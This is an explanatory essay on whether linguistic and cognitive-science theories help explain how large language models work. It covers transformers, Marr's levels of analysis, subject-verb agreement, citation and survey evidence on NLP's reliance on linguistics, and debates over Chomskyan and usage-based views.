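# Linguistics and cognitive science in the interpretation of large language models

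## What engineers know about a language model, and what they do not

A language model is a neural network that engineers train to predict the next piece of a text. A large language model (LLM) is a big one, usually with further training to follow instructions. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs. Engineers can write down exactly how such a network computes its output, but they mostly cannot say what it has learned that makes the output good. Interpretability research tries to find out, mainly by examining the network's internal workings. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), every company at the frontier of AI now has an interpretability team. Linguists and cognitive scientists have worked on a similar problem for much longer, because they study the human mind, which nobody wrote either. Whether their theories apply to language models is disputed, and the answer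 depends on some details of how the models work.

### Predicting the next token

The text first has to become numbers. A program cuts it into tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which one common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness", whereas a linguist would cut it into "un", "happy" and "ness". Suppose each of the five words in the unfinished sentence "The keys to the cabinet" is one token. The model computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. A good model of English gives "are" a fairly high probability and "is" a lower one.

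During training, the model predicts the next token at each position in an enormous amount of text. The training program takes the probability *p* that the model gave to the actual next token and computes a loss of −log *p*. If "are" came next and had a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 0.7; at 0.01 it is about 4.6. The program then slightly adjusts all the network's weights, the numbers that govern its computation, to lower the loss. Later rounds of training use examples of instructions and good responses, human ratings of the model's answers, or problems that the model works through in writing before it answers.

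Nearly all current LLMs are built on the transformer, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call the standard architecture. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer does two things. The first is attention, which mixes information between positions. For position *i* it computes

output(*i*) = Σ *a*(*i*,*j*) · *v*(*j*), summed over position *i* and all earlier positions *j*,

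where *v*(*j*) is a vector computed from position *j*, and the weights *a*(*i*,*j*) add up to one and set how much each position contributes. A layer runs several of these operations side by side, and each is an "attention head". The second step processes the vector at each position separately. Keller and Eisenmann illustrate the joint effect with "bat": its vector may start out with features of both sports and animals, and lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier in the text. After the last layer the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token, and the scores into probabilities.

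The network's activations are the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes an input. They are different for each input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends.

In the example, the model makes its prediction from the vector at "cabinet", but the choice between "are" and "is" should depend on "keys", three positions earlier. If the model favours "are" because of "keys", attention must have carried information about "keys" forward, in one step or several. The architecture makes this possible but doesn't determine which heads do it, or whether a term like "plural subject" accurately describes what they carry.

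### What engineers write and what training produces

Engineers choose the architecture, the objective and the data. Dario Amodei of Anthropic gives a similar list for his company's models in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), and adds that the mechanisms inside "emerge organically from these ingredients". *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) describes the process more exactly. An architecture defines a set of networks {*f*<sub>w</sub>} with the same structure but different weights *w*, and the learning algorithm searches that set for a network with a low loss on the training data. People define the set and write the search procedure, but they don't write *w*, which may contain billions of numbers.

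At least the owner of a model can inspect all of those numbers, but Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that understanding a network also requires a description short enough to grasp. Fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, and students can understand those lines. After training, the same network has millions of weights, and nobody can explain how it tells a cat from a dog except by pointing to them. Three rules are enough to play unbeatable tic-tac-toe, but nobody has found a comparably short list for Go. The everyday world is even harder to compress because it involves so many particular facts, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns hold them. A network that copes with such a world has absorbed a great many of these facts, and any description short enough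 to grasp would leave most of them out.

This is a better argument against a short theory of a whole network than against a short theory of a part. Facts about balloons are hard to summarize, but the rule of English agreement fits in one sentence. Futrell and Mahowald (2025), in *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models*, cite an estimate that syntax makes up only a very small portion of the information needed to learn a language. Grammar is therefore one of the likelier places to find a compact description. Lillicrap and Kording themselves leave open the possibility that somebody will discover an "intermediate language" for trained networks.

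In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) point out that the training objective is the one thing about an LLM that people understand well, and that it can be used to predict the model's behavior. For example, a system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is a common string. GPT-4, a model from 2023, showed this pattern. When it had to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% of the time if the answer was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. The training objective helps predict where the model will fail, but it doesn't explain how the model counts.

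In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) show that the training recipe does not always determine the procedure a network learns. They trained transformers to compute the final order of a row of objects after a series of rearrangements. The networks learned one of two methods. Some combined neighbouring rearrangements into groups, then combined the groups, layer by layer. Others first worked out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half the possible answers, then used a grouping method to choose among the rest. Both methods appeared even among training runs that differed only in the order of the data, and networks that used the first method tended to handle longer sequences better.

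The complete training recipe, including the random starting weights and the order of examples, determines the result, but engineers have to run the training and examine the network to find out what that result is. Li and colleagues could steer networks towards the odd-or-even method by training them on that subproblem first, so researchers can study how the recipe affects the mechanism. Their task is small and artificial, and they leave open whether models use the same methods on ordinary language.

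### Marr's three levels

The question "How does it work?" can mean several things, and the usual way to separate them comes from the study of vision. In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr argued that to fully understand any information-processing device, we must understand it at three levels, which he explained using a supermarket cash register.

The top level is the computational one, which describes what the device does and why that is the right thing to do. A cash register adds prices rather than multiplying them because of what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not depend on the order of the goods, or on whether they are split into two piles and paid for separately. Returning an item should cancel its price. Marr notes that these conditions together define addition, so one can work out what the machine must compute without opening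 it.

The algorithmic level describes how the device represents numbers and the steps it uses to combine them. Most cash registers work on decimal digits, starting from the right and carrying. The implementation level describes the physical machinery that carries out those steps. A child adding on paper may follow the same steps as a cash register, though the physical parts are quite different.

Marr stressed that the levels are only loosely coupled, and language models bear him out. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the rough size of the sum while another works out its last digit, and the two then combine to give 95. The computation is the cash register's and the algorithm is not. Asked how it got the answer, Claude describes carrying the one, so its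 own account is no guide to the algorithm. (Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's total computation.)

For "The keys to the cabinet", an engineer can say at the computational level that the model estimates the probability of the next token. This is equally true of every other sentence, so it explains little about this one. A linguist can say more specifically that an English verb agrees in number with its subject, and that the subject here is the whole phrase, whose head noun is "keys". Writers mostly follow this rule, so a network that predicts their text well has to conform to it somehow.

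At the algorithmic level, a model could choose the verb in several ways. It might store common strings of words. It might match the verb to the nearest noun, which works for most sentences but fails here because the nearest noun is "cabinet". Or it might pick out the head of the subject. Futrell and Mahowald observe that a model that counts strings of fewer than five words cannot solve the example, since such strings are too short to include both "keys" and the verb. A few extra words before the verb make longer strings fail too. They also report results on sentences of this type for GPT-2, a model from 2019. It always gave the correct verb the higher probability after a plural subject, but did so in only 79% of cases after a singular one. People who have to produce the verb get it right about 85% of the time. A nearest-noun rule therefore cannot fully explain GPT-2's results, but these figures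 are not enough to identify what does. At the level of implementation, the question is which attention heads and activations carry the information that "keys" is plural to the position where the model predicts the verb.

Marr thought the top level mattered most. He wrote that trying to understand perception from neurons alone is like trying to understand bird flight from feathers alone, because feathers make sense only to someone who knows aerodynamics. The argument for using linguistics to study language models is similar. A researcher with access to every weight still needs some idea of what grammatical agreement is before looking for the parts that handle it. This may not always be true, since some methods search a network for structure without using linguistic theory. Ku and colleagues also caution that neural networks blur the line between Marr's two lower levels, algorithm and implementation.

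### What linguistics and cognitive science have to offer

Linguistics supplies the idea that sentences have hierarchical structure, in which words form phrases and phrases sit inside larger phrases. English questions show why this matters. Two rules would turn "The man is happy" into "Is the man happy?" One moves the first "is" to the front, and the other moves the "is" of the main clause. The rules give different results for "The man who is tall is happy". The first yields "Is the man who tall is happy?", which no English speaker says, and the second gives the right question. A learner that has met only short sentences has evidence for both rules, so its behaviour on longer ones reveals which it has adopted.

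Linguists also distinguish competence, the knowledge a speaker has, from performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion. A tired speaker may say "the keys to the cabinet is" and still know English grammar. Marr connected this distinction to his own scheme by arguing that Noam Chomsky's 1965 grammar was a theory at the computational level, because it specified what structure a sentence has but not how anyone works that structure out.

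Some critics say the distinction between competence and performance does not apply to networks, because people have an error-free competence behind their slips, while a network has only its error-prone performance. Futrell and Mahowald reply that researchers can separate the information in a network's vectors from the success of the component that reads it out. They also point out that we observe only performance in people too, and always have to infer competence. This second reply seems right that the same kind of evidence would count for competence in a network, but it does not show that any given network has it.

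Linguists disagree about what grammatical knowledge consists of, and three traditions matter for language models.

Generative linguistics, which Chomsky founded in the 1950s, explains language by mental rules that build hierarchical structures. Chomsky argued that statistics could not capture grammar, because "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical and the same words in reverse are not, though neither sequence had probably ever occurred in English. Many in this tradition also hold that children are born with a universal grammar that limits which languages they can learn.

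Usage-based linguistics holds that people learn grammar by generalising from the language they hear and use. Rules, or behaviour that looks like rules, emerge from the statistics of use and don't require a separate innate system.

Distributional semantics is a theory of meaning that goes back to J. R. Firth and Zellig Harris in the 1950s. It models a word's meaning by the contexts in which the word occurs, so words that occur in similar contexts get similar meanings. Futrell and Mahowald count Harris's work among the intellectual ancestors of language models.

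Cognitive science contributes methods more than a theory of language, because cognitive scientists have long had to infer hidden processes from behaviour. In one classic result that Ku and colleagues describe, people react faster to "a canary can sing" than to "a canary can fly". Psychologists explained the slower response by an extra step in memory, from canary to bird and then from bird to flying. Errors also help identify the underlying process, because different algorithms fail in different ways. Marr abandoned his first account of how the brain matches the images from the two eyes largely because of evidence from perceptual experiments. Similarity judgments are a third source of evidence. With enough ratings of how similar pairs of colours are, researchers can reconstruct the colour wheel.

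Researchers can readily study errors and similarity judgments in language models, as they do in people. Reaction times have no simple equivalent, because a standard transformer runs the same layers for an easy token as for a hard one. Behavioural methods are also useful to outsiders, who often can study only a model's behaviour because the weights of many leading models are secret.

### Two questions, and two aims

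Whether the people who build language models know and use these theories and methods is a separate question from whether the theories and methods explain what the models do. A company might employ many linguists and learn little from them about its models, or employ none while linguists elsewhere explain its models rather well.

A theory of language models may still be possible, even though engineers have built them without one. Futrell and Mahowald use the history of the steam engine to criticise the narrow focus of generative linguistics. Sadi Carnot could not answer the pressing questions about steam engines with the mechanics of his day, so in 1824 he devised a new concept, which later developed into entropy. This history also suggests that the right concepts for language models may not have been developed yet.

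Researchers also have two aims that are easily confused. Futrell and Mahowald mainly want to know what models can teach us about human language, while Ku and colleagues want to use the science of the human mind to understand models. An experiment on "The keys to the cabinet" can serve both aims, but the same finding may matter more for one than for the other. For example, language models learn from orders of magnitude more words than a child hears. This is a serious problem for anyone using a model to stand in for a child, but it hardly matters to someone studying how the model arrives at "are".

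One argument would connect the two aims. Futrell and Mahowald borrow the "Contravariance Principle" from the study of vision. It holds that harder problems have fewer solutions, so very different systems tend to converge on the same one. If using language is hard, theories of how people do it are a sensible first guess about how models do it. Adding two numbers is not a hard problem, and Claude does it differently from the way people are taught at school. The principle gives researchers a reason to look for solutions that people and models share in language, but they have to check whether these exist one phenomenon at a time.

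## How much linguistics and cognitive science the builders use

The people who build large language models put very little linguistic theory into them. Linguists and cognitive scientists did contribute to the research that led to LLMs, and linguists still supply many of the tests and datasets used with them. The evidence comes from the history of language technology, citation counts and surveys. Nearly all of it describes researchers who publish, and they often don't build the leading models.

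### From hand-written rules to learning from data

Early translation programs consisted of rules that linguists wrote by hand. Speech recognition posed an important challenge to this approach. IBM started a continuous speech recognition group in early 1972. Senior management at first concluded that the group would need linguists' help, according to Jelinek (2009), an information theorist who led it for many years.

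Jelinek's group came to treat recognition as a problem of probability. Given a sound signal *A*, the program looked for the sequence of words *W* that made

P(*A* | *W*) · P(*W*)

as large as possible. The first factor is the probability that someone saying those words would produce that sound. The second is the probability of the words themselves, and the group called the component that estimated it a "language model". In Tangora, a dictation system that the group began around 1978, this component predicted each word from the two before it, using statistics from data and no grammar. Today's LLMs estimate the same kind of probability from far more context.

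Jelinek is best known for a joke, usually repeated as "Every time I fire a linguist, the performance of the speech recognizer goes ...". Sources disagree about what he said. According to a web page titled *Fred Jelinek*, he remembered saying "Anytime a linguist leaves the group the recognition rate goes up" in December 1988, while the speech researcher Roger Moore recalled a version about firing a "phonetician/linguist". In a 2004 talk, "Some of My Best Friends Are Linguists", Jelinek said that his group had never been hostile to linguistics but had struggled to get linguistic knowledge into its statistical systems. The joke is about what improved one kind of system with the methods of the time, not about whether a linguist could have explained what the system had learned.

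Neural networks took the change further. Many statistical systems still relied on features that experts had chosen, such as a word's part of speech. In 2011 Ronan Collobert and colleagues proposed learning language tasks "from scratch", without such features. By 2015 Christopher Manning, a linguist and computer scientist at Stanford, was describing deep learning as a tsunami that had hit the conferences on natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds technology for processing text. But in an essay that Nautilus republished as *Last Words* (2017), he told his colleagues not to panic. He wrote that the gains on higher-level language tasks had been modest so far, and that machine learning would always need people who understood the problem and could design for it. He gave the example of Universal Dependencies, a shared scheme for annotating the grammar of different languages.

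Four years later, the AI researcher Richard Sutton argued in his essay "The Bitter Lesson" that general methods that use more computing power eventually far outperform methods that build in expert knowledge.

Sutton's view has held up better than Manning's as a description of how people build LLMs. In *Natural Language Processing RELIES on Linguistics*, Opitz, Wein and Schneider (2025) looked for built-in assumptions about grammar or meaning in the published training procedure of Meta's Llama 3.1. They found none, although they defend linguistics and would have been glad to find some. In *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language*, Popescu-Belis (2026) compares the main approaches in the history of NLP with theories of the human language capacity and concludes that LLMs are only distantly related to cognitive models of language.

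Earlier neural network research had closer ties to both fields. Manning pointed out that David Rumelhart and Jay McClelland, who led this research in the 1980s, were trying to understand cognition. In 1991 the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman trained a small network to predict the next word in sentences with relative clauses. He cited Chomsky, but also Charles Fillmore, Talmy Givón, George Lakoff and Ronald Langacker, who developed quite different accounts of grammar. Linguists can therefore object when some writers say that theoretical linguistics played no role in deep learning for language, since this is plausible only if "theoretical linguistics" means only generative grammar. The objection seems right about the origins of neural language models. It is weaker for current models, because an engineer can adopt next-word prediction without reading anything Elman read.

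### What the papers cite

Citations are a rough measure of what researchers take from other fields. *We are Who We Cite* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2023) traced 3.1 million citations made by about 77,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, the archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics. A classifier with 86% accuracy assigned the cited papers to 23 fields. Computer science received 81.8% of the citations, linguistics 7.6%, mathematics 2.8% and psychology 2.6%.

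The share of NLP papers' citations that goes to linguistics has been falling. Computer science's share rose from about 54% in 1990 to 83% in 2020. Linguistics received 60.3% of the remaining citations in 2000 but 26.9% in 2020, so fewer than one in twenty of all citations in 2020 went to linguistics. Psychology's share grew, but Wahle and colleagues think this is probably because NLP applications make more use of psychological models of behaviour, emotion and well-being. That would have little to do with how people process sentences.

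Wahle and colleagues also computed an index of how widely a field spreads its citations:

1 − Σ *p*<sub>f</sub>², summed over all fields *f*,

where *p*<sub>f</sub> is the share of citations that go to field *f*. The index is 0 if every citation goes to one field, and it gets closer to 1 as the citations spread out. For NLP papers it fell by 0.18 between 1980 and 2020, while the average for all 23 fields rose by 0.08. NLP still cites linguistics more than the average field does, by 6.3 percentage points, but it cites psychology 5 points less.

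Some of this decline may reflect citation habits more than a loss of influence. The share of NLP papers' citations that went to other NLP papers rose from 5% in 1980 to 40% in 2020, but Wahle and colleagues note that the cited papers may themselves cite outside work. For example, researchers who use a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of sentences, will probably cite the parser and not the linguists whose categories it uses. Other papers cite Chomsky in the introduction and then use none of his ideas. Citation counts are therefore poor evidence of which ideas a field's systems use, though they are decent evidence of where its attention has gone.

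Zhang (2025), in *Internal and External Impacts of Natural Language Processing Papers*, examined which kinds of NLP paper other people cite. Zhang matched 21,104 papers from three leading conferences with citations in research articles, patents, media and policy documents, and used GPT-4o to assign each paper to one of 25 topics. A topic's score is its average number of citations per paper divided by the average for all papers. Language modelling was the only topic to score above 1 in all four kinds of document. Phonology and morphology, linguistic theory and psycholinguistics, and discourse and pragmatics all scored below 1 in all four. Syntax did better, at least in patents, which heavily cite papers on tagging and parsing.

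The ACL Anthology is also becoming a less complete record of the field. Jurgens (2026) points out in *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences* that the papers introducing GPT-3, InstructGPT and chain-of-thought prompting (asking a model to write out its reasoning) all appeared at NeurIPS, a general machine-learning conference. Jurgens followed 4,181 established NLP authors across conferences and journals in NLP, machine learning and general AI. The share of their papers at ACL venues stayed close to 80% until 2020, then fell to 63% by 2025. The share at general machine-learning venues rose from about 4% in 2015 to 31% in 2025.

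If papers at machine-learning conferences cite less linguistics, the 7.6% that Wahle and colleagues found overstates how much the field as a whole cites it, though perhaps not by much. Jurgens estimates that more than half of the gain at machine-learning venues came from authors who kept to the same broad topics but changed where they submitted their papers.

### What researchers say they believe

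*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey conducted in May and June 2022. The results cover 327 people who had co-authored at least two papers at ACL venues in the previous three years, about 5% of those eligible. Respondents said whether they agreed with a series of statements, then guessed how many of their colleagues would agree.

In a survey of NLP researchers, half agreed that explicit representations of linguistic structure, such as syntax or semantic graphs, would be necessary to solve some important practical problems, and 51% said the same of strong built-in assumptions designed by experts, such as universal grammar. Only 17% thought that scaling up existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP, although respondents had guessed, on average, that 47% would think so. Most (82%) wanted the field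 to take more from disciplines such as sociolinguistics and cognitive science, compared with an average guess of 53%.

In 2022, NLP researchers valued linguistics and related fields more than they thought their colleagues did. Michael and colleagues ask why there isn't more interdisciplinary work if so many people want it. They suggest that few researchers know how to get useful results from it, a difficulty Jelinek also had at IBM.

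Of the respondents, 61% thought it likely that at least one of the five most-cited systems in 2030 would take clear inspiration from specific, non-trivial results of the last 50 years of linguistics or cognitive science. This surprised Michael and colleagues, because the most-cited systems of 2022 seemed to them to use little from cognitive science beyond rough notions of neurons, attention and tokens, all of which predate those 50 years.

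These answers are a weak guide to opinion in 2026. The survey closed about five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the leading models have improved greatly since then without any explicit linguistic structure that their makers have disclosed. Academics also made up 73% of the sample, and 85% of them wanted more from other disciplines, compared with 68% of people in industry.

More recent surveys have covered other topics. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) received complete responses from 303 researchers, including linguists and cognitive scientists. Only 29% regarded current NLP systems as intelligent, and 16.2% saw developing intelligent systems as a goal of their research. These figures are weak evidence of the demand for cognitive science, because researchers who doubt that a model is intelligent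 may still find psychological methods useful for studying it. All such surveys are small. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), a survey of 155 researchers on data collection, reports that recent surveys of the NLP community had 135 to 327 respondents, and presents its own results as describing only the people who answered.

### Whether interpretability affects what people build

Linguistics could also reach the builders indirectly, if it helps interpretability researchers and their findings then help the builders. Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *From Insights to Actions*, studied the second step. They collected every paper from two major NLP conferences, ACL and EMNLP, between 2018 and 2023, plus the papers that these cited and the papers that cited them, 185,384 in total. They also surveyed 138 researchers and practitioners, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability.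 They define "interpretability and analysis" broadly, as any work that aims at a deeper understanding of how NLP systems behave or work inside.

Most citations to interpretability research come from papers on other subjects. Mosbach and colleagues looked at papers on other subjects that drew heavily on the ten most-cited interpretability papers, and found that over a third proposed new methods, such as ways to reduce bias.

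The influence is weaker on the most prominent work. According to automatic labels from the search engine Semantic Scholar, 28 of the 50 most-cited papers outside interpretability were not "highly influenced" by any interpretability paper. In the survey, 72% of respondents considered interpretability very important for work on bias and 63% for work on reasoning, but 31% considered it unimportant for engineering LLMs, the area where respondents saw the least impact. Most thought progress in the previous five years would have been slower, but not impossible, without interpretability. Respondents who worked on interpretability gave it less credit than the others did.

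Some sceptics told Mosbach and colleagues that good models need only scale and performance, and that interpretability matters for understanding models but not for building them. If these sceptics are right, builders' neglect of linguistics is not evidence that it would fail to explain their models.

### The case that the field still relies on linguistics

Opitz and colleagues make the fullest recent case for linguistics in NLP. They concede at the start that researchers who knew little about language could perhaps have built much the same systems, but they think the field around those systems would be poorer without linguistics. They organise their examples under the acronym RELIES, for resources, evaluation, low-resource settings, interpretability, explanation and the study of language.

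| Facet | An example from Opitz and colleagues | What it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Universal Dependencies, which now covers over 150 languages | Building and evaluating systems |
| Evaluation | Test sets that reveal whether a metric for translation quality penalises a reversed negation | Evaluating systems |
| Low-resource settings | Speech recognition for Canadian languages in which new text is full of unseen words | Building systems |
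| Interpretability and explanation | Pairs of sentences that differ in grammaticality, for studying single neurons | Understanding models |
| Study of language | Parsers that let linguists search texts for grammatical patterns | Understanding human language |

Most of these facets concern building and testing. In the study of language, NLP mostly helps linguists, by supplying tools, rather than drawing on their work. Evaluation is somewhat relevant to how models work, since a test that isolates negation shows what a system gets wrong and may suggest why. But only interpretability and explanation, which Opitz and colleagues treat together, are directly about understanding models.

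Some of the other examples may also soon be out of date. Opitz and colleagues cite an experiment, published by Garrett Tanzer and colleagues in 2024, in which LLMs had to translate a language using a linguist's grammar book. The largest models did considerably worse than a person with linguistic training who had read the same book. There have been several generations of models since, and newer ones may do better, but the task still depends on a book that a linguist had to write.

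Opitz and colleagues argue mainly that linguistics gives interpretability researchers a vocabulary. To explain a model, researchers have to connect its internal numbers with concepts that people understand, and linguistics has many precise ones. For example, some researchers have proposed that a language model processes a sentence in the same order as an older NLP system, identifying parts of speech first, then syntax, then aspects of meaning. The evidence is mixed, but nobody could have stated the hypothesis without linguistic terms. Opitz and colleagues accept that some interpretability methods use no linguistics, but argue that researchers still rely on linguistic analysis to judge whether the results of those methods are meaningful.

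Linguistic terms are useful to builders, but their usefulness doesn't show that any linguistic theory is true of a model. An engineer can report that a translation system has trouble with cleft sentences ("It was Mary who left") without any view on how people or networks represent them. Many of the most useful terms are also shared by rival schools. Generative and usage-based linguists both talk about subjects and plurals, so a researcher who finds something like a plural subject inside a model has no reason yet to prefer either theory.

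### Inside the companies

Published papers are a poor guide to what happens inside the companies that build the leading models. Mosbach and colleagues acknowledge that a vast amount of work on mechanistic interpretability, which looks for the internal parts and steps that cause a behaviour, appears on online forums and the blogs of companies such as Anthropic. Their citation graph starts from conference papers, so it may miss influential work of this kind. Only one of their survey respondents was an industry practitioner who did not do research. In the survey by Michael and colleagues, only 22% of respondents worked in industry, and 62% of those described their jobs as publication-oriented. Engineers who never publish could not qualify for that survey.

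None of these studies records how many linguists, psychologists or neuroscientists work on the companies' interpretability teams, but the companies' publications give some idea of where the teams look for methods. When Anthropic described how Claude adds 36 and 59, it said that it took inspiration from neuroscience. Neuroscientists record activity inside a system and interfere with it to see what changes, and researchers can do both to a network without any theory of grammar. The teams may still use linguistics, since someone without a degree in it can learn what a plural subject is and look for one inside a model.

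## Arguments over which theory of language applies

Schools of linguistics share terms such as "plural subject" but disagree about what they stand for, and language models have sharpened the disagreement. Some researchers think the models have made linguistic theory obsolete, while others think the models have nothing to do with language as linguists understand it. A third group holds that linguistic theory describes both people and models at a suitable level of abstraction. The literary scholar Leif Weatherby prefers an older theory, structuralism, and wants to leave the mind out of the analysis.

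Most of these writers are chiefly interested in human language, so not all of their arguments bear on how a model works.

### The claim that models replace linguistic theory

The cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi argues that language models undermine Chomsky's approach to language. Suzuki and Sugawara (2026), in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, summarise his argument roughly as follows:

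1. Language models learn sophisticated patterns of syntax and meaning.
2. They learn these by prediction alone, without explicit grammatical rules or an innate universal grammar.
3. So learning a language does not require such rules or an innate grammar, and theories that depend on them lose much of their support.

In "Large language models are better than theoretical linguists at theoretical linguistics" (2024), Ben Ambridge and Liam Blything argue that LLMs are better than traditional theories at predicting which verbs people will accept in which constructions. For example, English speakers accept "She broke the vase" but not "She laughed the boy". Ambridge and Blything compare language to a financial market or an insect colony, whose behaviour comes from a huge number of interactions and not from a few simple principles. If they are right, linguists who insist on elegant theories are looking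 for the wrong kind of explanation.

Piantadosi's argument works well against the claim, made by some linguists, that statistical learning could never succeed. As Futrell and Mahowald recount, Martin Everaert, Chomsky and others wrote in 2015 that statistical methods without built-in structure could not distinguish "How many cars did they ask if the mechanics fixed?" from the ungrammatical "How many mechanics did they ask if fixed the cars?" Language models have since learned a good deal about such sentences.

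The linguists were sceptical because any finite set of sentences fits many different grammars, so a learner needs some preference among them, which researchers call an inductive bias. Statisticians traditionally held that a learner must be restricted to a limited range of hypotheses, or it would memorise its data and do badly on anything new. On the linguists' account, universal grammar restricted children in this way by ruling out the bad grammars in advance.

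Deep learning upset the view that a learner must have hard limits on its hypotheses to generalise well. As engineers enlarge a network, its error on new data first falls, then rises as the network becomes flexible enough to memorise its training data. If they keep enlarging it, the error often falls again, a pattern called double descent. Futrell and Mahowald conclude that a very flexible learner can generalise well if it has a soft preference for simple hypotheses, even without a hard limit on which hypotheses it can consider. The learner still needs an inductive bias, but that bias need not resemble a grammar.

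Suzuki and Sugawara compare language models to Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation, in which two types of counter move around a grid under the rule that about a third of a counter's neighbours should be of its own type. Even this mild rule produces segregation, which casts doubt on the belief that segregation requires strong prejudice but does not show how any actual city became segregated. Similarly, a network that learns syntax without a universal grammar shows only that it is possible for some learner with some amount of data. Because LLMs train on thousands of times more language than a child hears, a generative linguist can still maintain that children need an innate grammar. Futrell and Mahowald reply that building linguistic structure into networks has made learning somewhat more efficient but has not come close to closing this gap in data.

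The claim that models are the better theory is harder to defend. Jordan Kodner and colleagues replied to Piantadosi in 2023 that a scientific theory must be interpretable and explanatory as well as accurate. Suzuki and Sugawara group Kodner and colleagues with Danny Fox, Roni Katzir and Stefan Müller, who also regard LLMs' performance as irrelevant to theoretical linguistics. Fox and Katzir object that the models lack central properties of human language, including compositionality (how a phrase's meaning depends on the meanings of its parts) and the error-free competence discussed earlier.

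Kodner's objection seems right, and it is even stronger if the aim is to explain the models, because a network cannot serve as the explanation of its own behaviour. If an LLM were the best theory of English, someone who asked why it gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet" would learn only that the best theory of English does so.

Ambridge and Blything could answer that no simpler explanation exists. In their reply to critics, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) find the same pessimism among AI researchers. Geoffrey Hinton, for instance, has argued that if there were simple rules for spotting a pedestrian in an image, the problem would have been solved long ago. He may well be right about pedestrians, but linguists do have a short rule for English agreement. A network's own procedure for agreement may or may not be as short.

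### The claim that models are irrelevant to language

Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models are not about natural language*, call LLMs useless for linguistics. Their main argument goes back to Chomsky's work in the 1950s. Futrell and Mahowald, who reject it, set out its steps:

1. A language is a formal system that generates sentences from structural representations.
2. Language models are statistical models trained on strings of words.
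3. Chomsky established in 1957 that the statistics of strings are not enough to characterise such a system.
4. So language models do not model language.

Chomsky's evidence was "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and its reversal. He reasoned that any statistical model would reject both on identical grounds, since both were presumably new. This is true of a model that only counts the sequences it has seen. But a model that has learned from other sentences that "colorless" behaves like an adjective and "sleep" like a verb can assign a higher probability to the first sentence, because its order of adjectives, noun, verb and adverb is common in English.

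A model can also be both statistical and hierarchical. A probabilistic context-free grammar has rules such as "a sentence consists of a noun phrase and a verb phrase", each with a probability. It gives a sentence *s* the probability

P(*s*) = Σ P(*t*), summed over all trees *t* that the rules allow for *s*,

where P(*t*) is the product of the probabilities of the rules in the tree. This grammar assigns probabilities to strings, but it does so by way of phrases inside phrases. Futrell and Mahowald therefore deny that the conclusion follows. They add that children learn from a stream of sound, and nobody infers that children can represent only sounds.

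Chomsky was right that probability and grammaticality are different. Futrell and Mahowald report that GPT-2 gives "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2<sup>−49</sup> and "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2<sup>−55</sup>. The grammatical sentence is about 64 times less probable because its words are rarer. To test a model's grammar, researchers therefore have to compare sentences that match in other respects, rather than rely on raw probabilities.

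Refuting the string-statistics argument removes an in-principle objection to the claim that language models can represent hierarchical structure, but it does not show that any particular model does. Futrell and Mahowald treat that as an empirical question and think the evidence already favours a positive answer.

Bolhuis and colleagues also point to differences in learning and energy use. Children go through stages in which they use structures that adults around them never use. The researchers also claim that models learn "impossible" languages as easily as real ones, though training experiments have put this in dispute. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, while xAI's computing centre in Memphis reportedly needed 70 megawatts. Futrell and Mahowald answer that many of the models linguists study are small, and that training one at home would use about 36 cents' worth of electricity.

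Annika McDermott-Hinman and Roman Feiman give a better example of the difference. Successive groups of deaf children at a school in Nicaragua developed a sign language, and each group added structure that was missing from the signing it had seen. It is not obvious why a model that learns to reproduce the statistics of its training text would add such structure.

These differences, like the gap in training data, are no reason to avoid linguistic theory when explaining the LLM itself. Addition is the right description of what Marr's cash register computes, even though the register does not learn arithmetic as a child does.

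Critics also compare language models with the epicycles of ancient astronomy. Ptolemy placed the Earth at the centre of the universe and described the planets' paths using circles that moved on other circles. An astronomer can reproduce any path with enough circles, so matching the planets' paths accurately does not show how they really move. By the same argument, if a neural network can approximate any pattern, its success with language reveals nothing about language.

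*Large Language Models are not Models of Natural Language* (2021) makes a version of this argument. Neural models also imitate computer code, and programming languages have explicit grammars. If a network's success with English were evidence that English has no such grammar, its success with Python would be evidence that Python has none, even though Python has one. The paper proposes the name "corpus model" instead of "language model".

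This is a sound objection to anyone who infers from a model's success alone that English has no rules. But what happens inside the model may still be worth explaining. If a craftsman builds a mechanical planetarium out of epicycles, a visitor has to understand epicycles to understand the planetarium, even if they describe the sky badly. The Python example also suggests a useful test, since engineers know Python's grammar exactly and can check whether a model that writes Python represents it.

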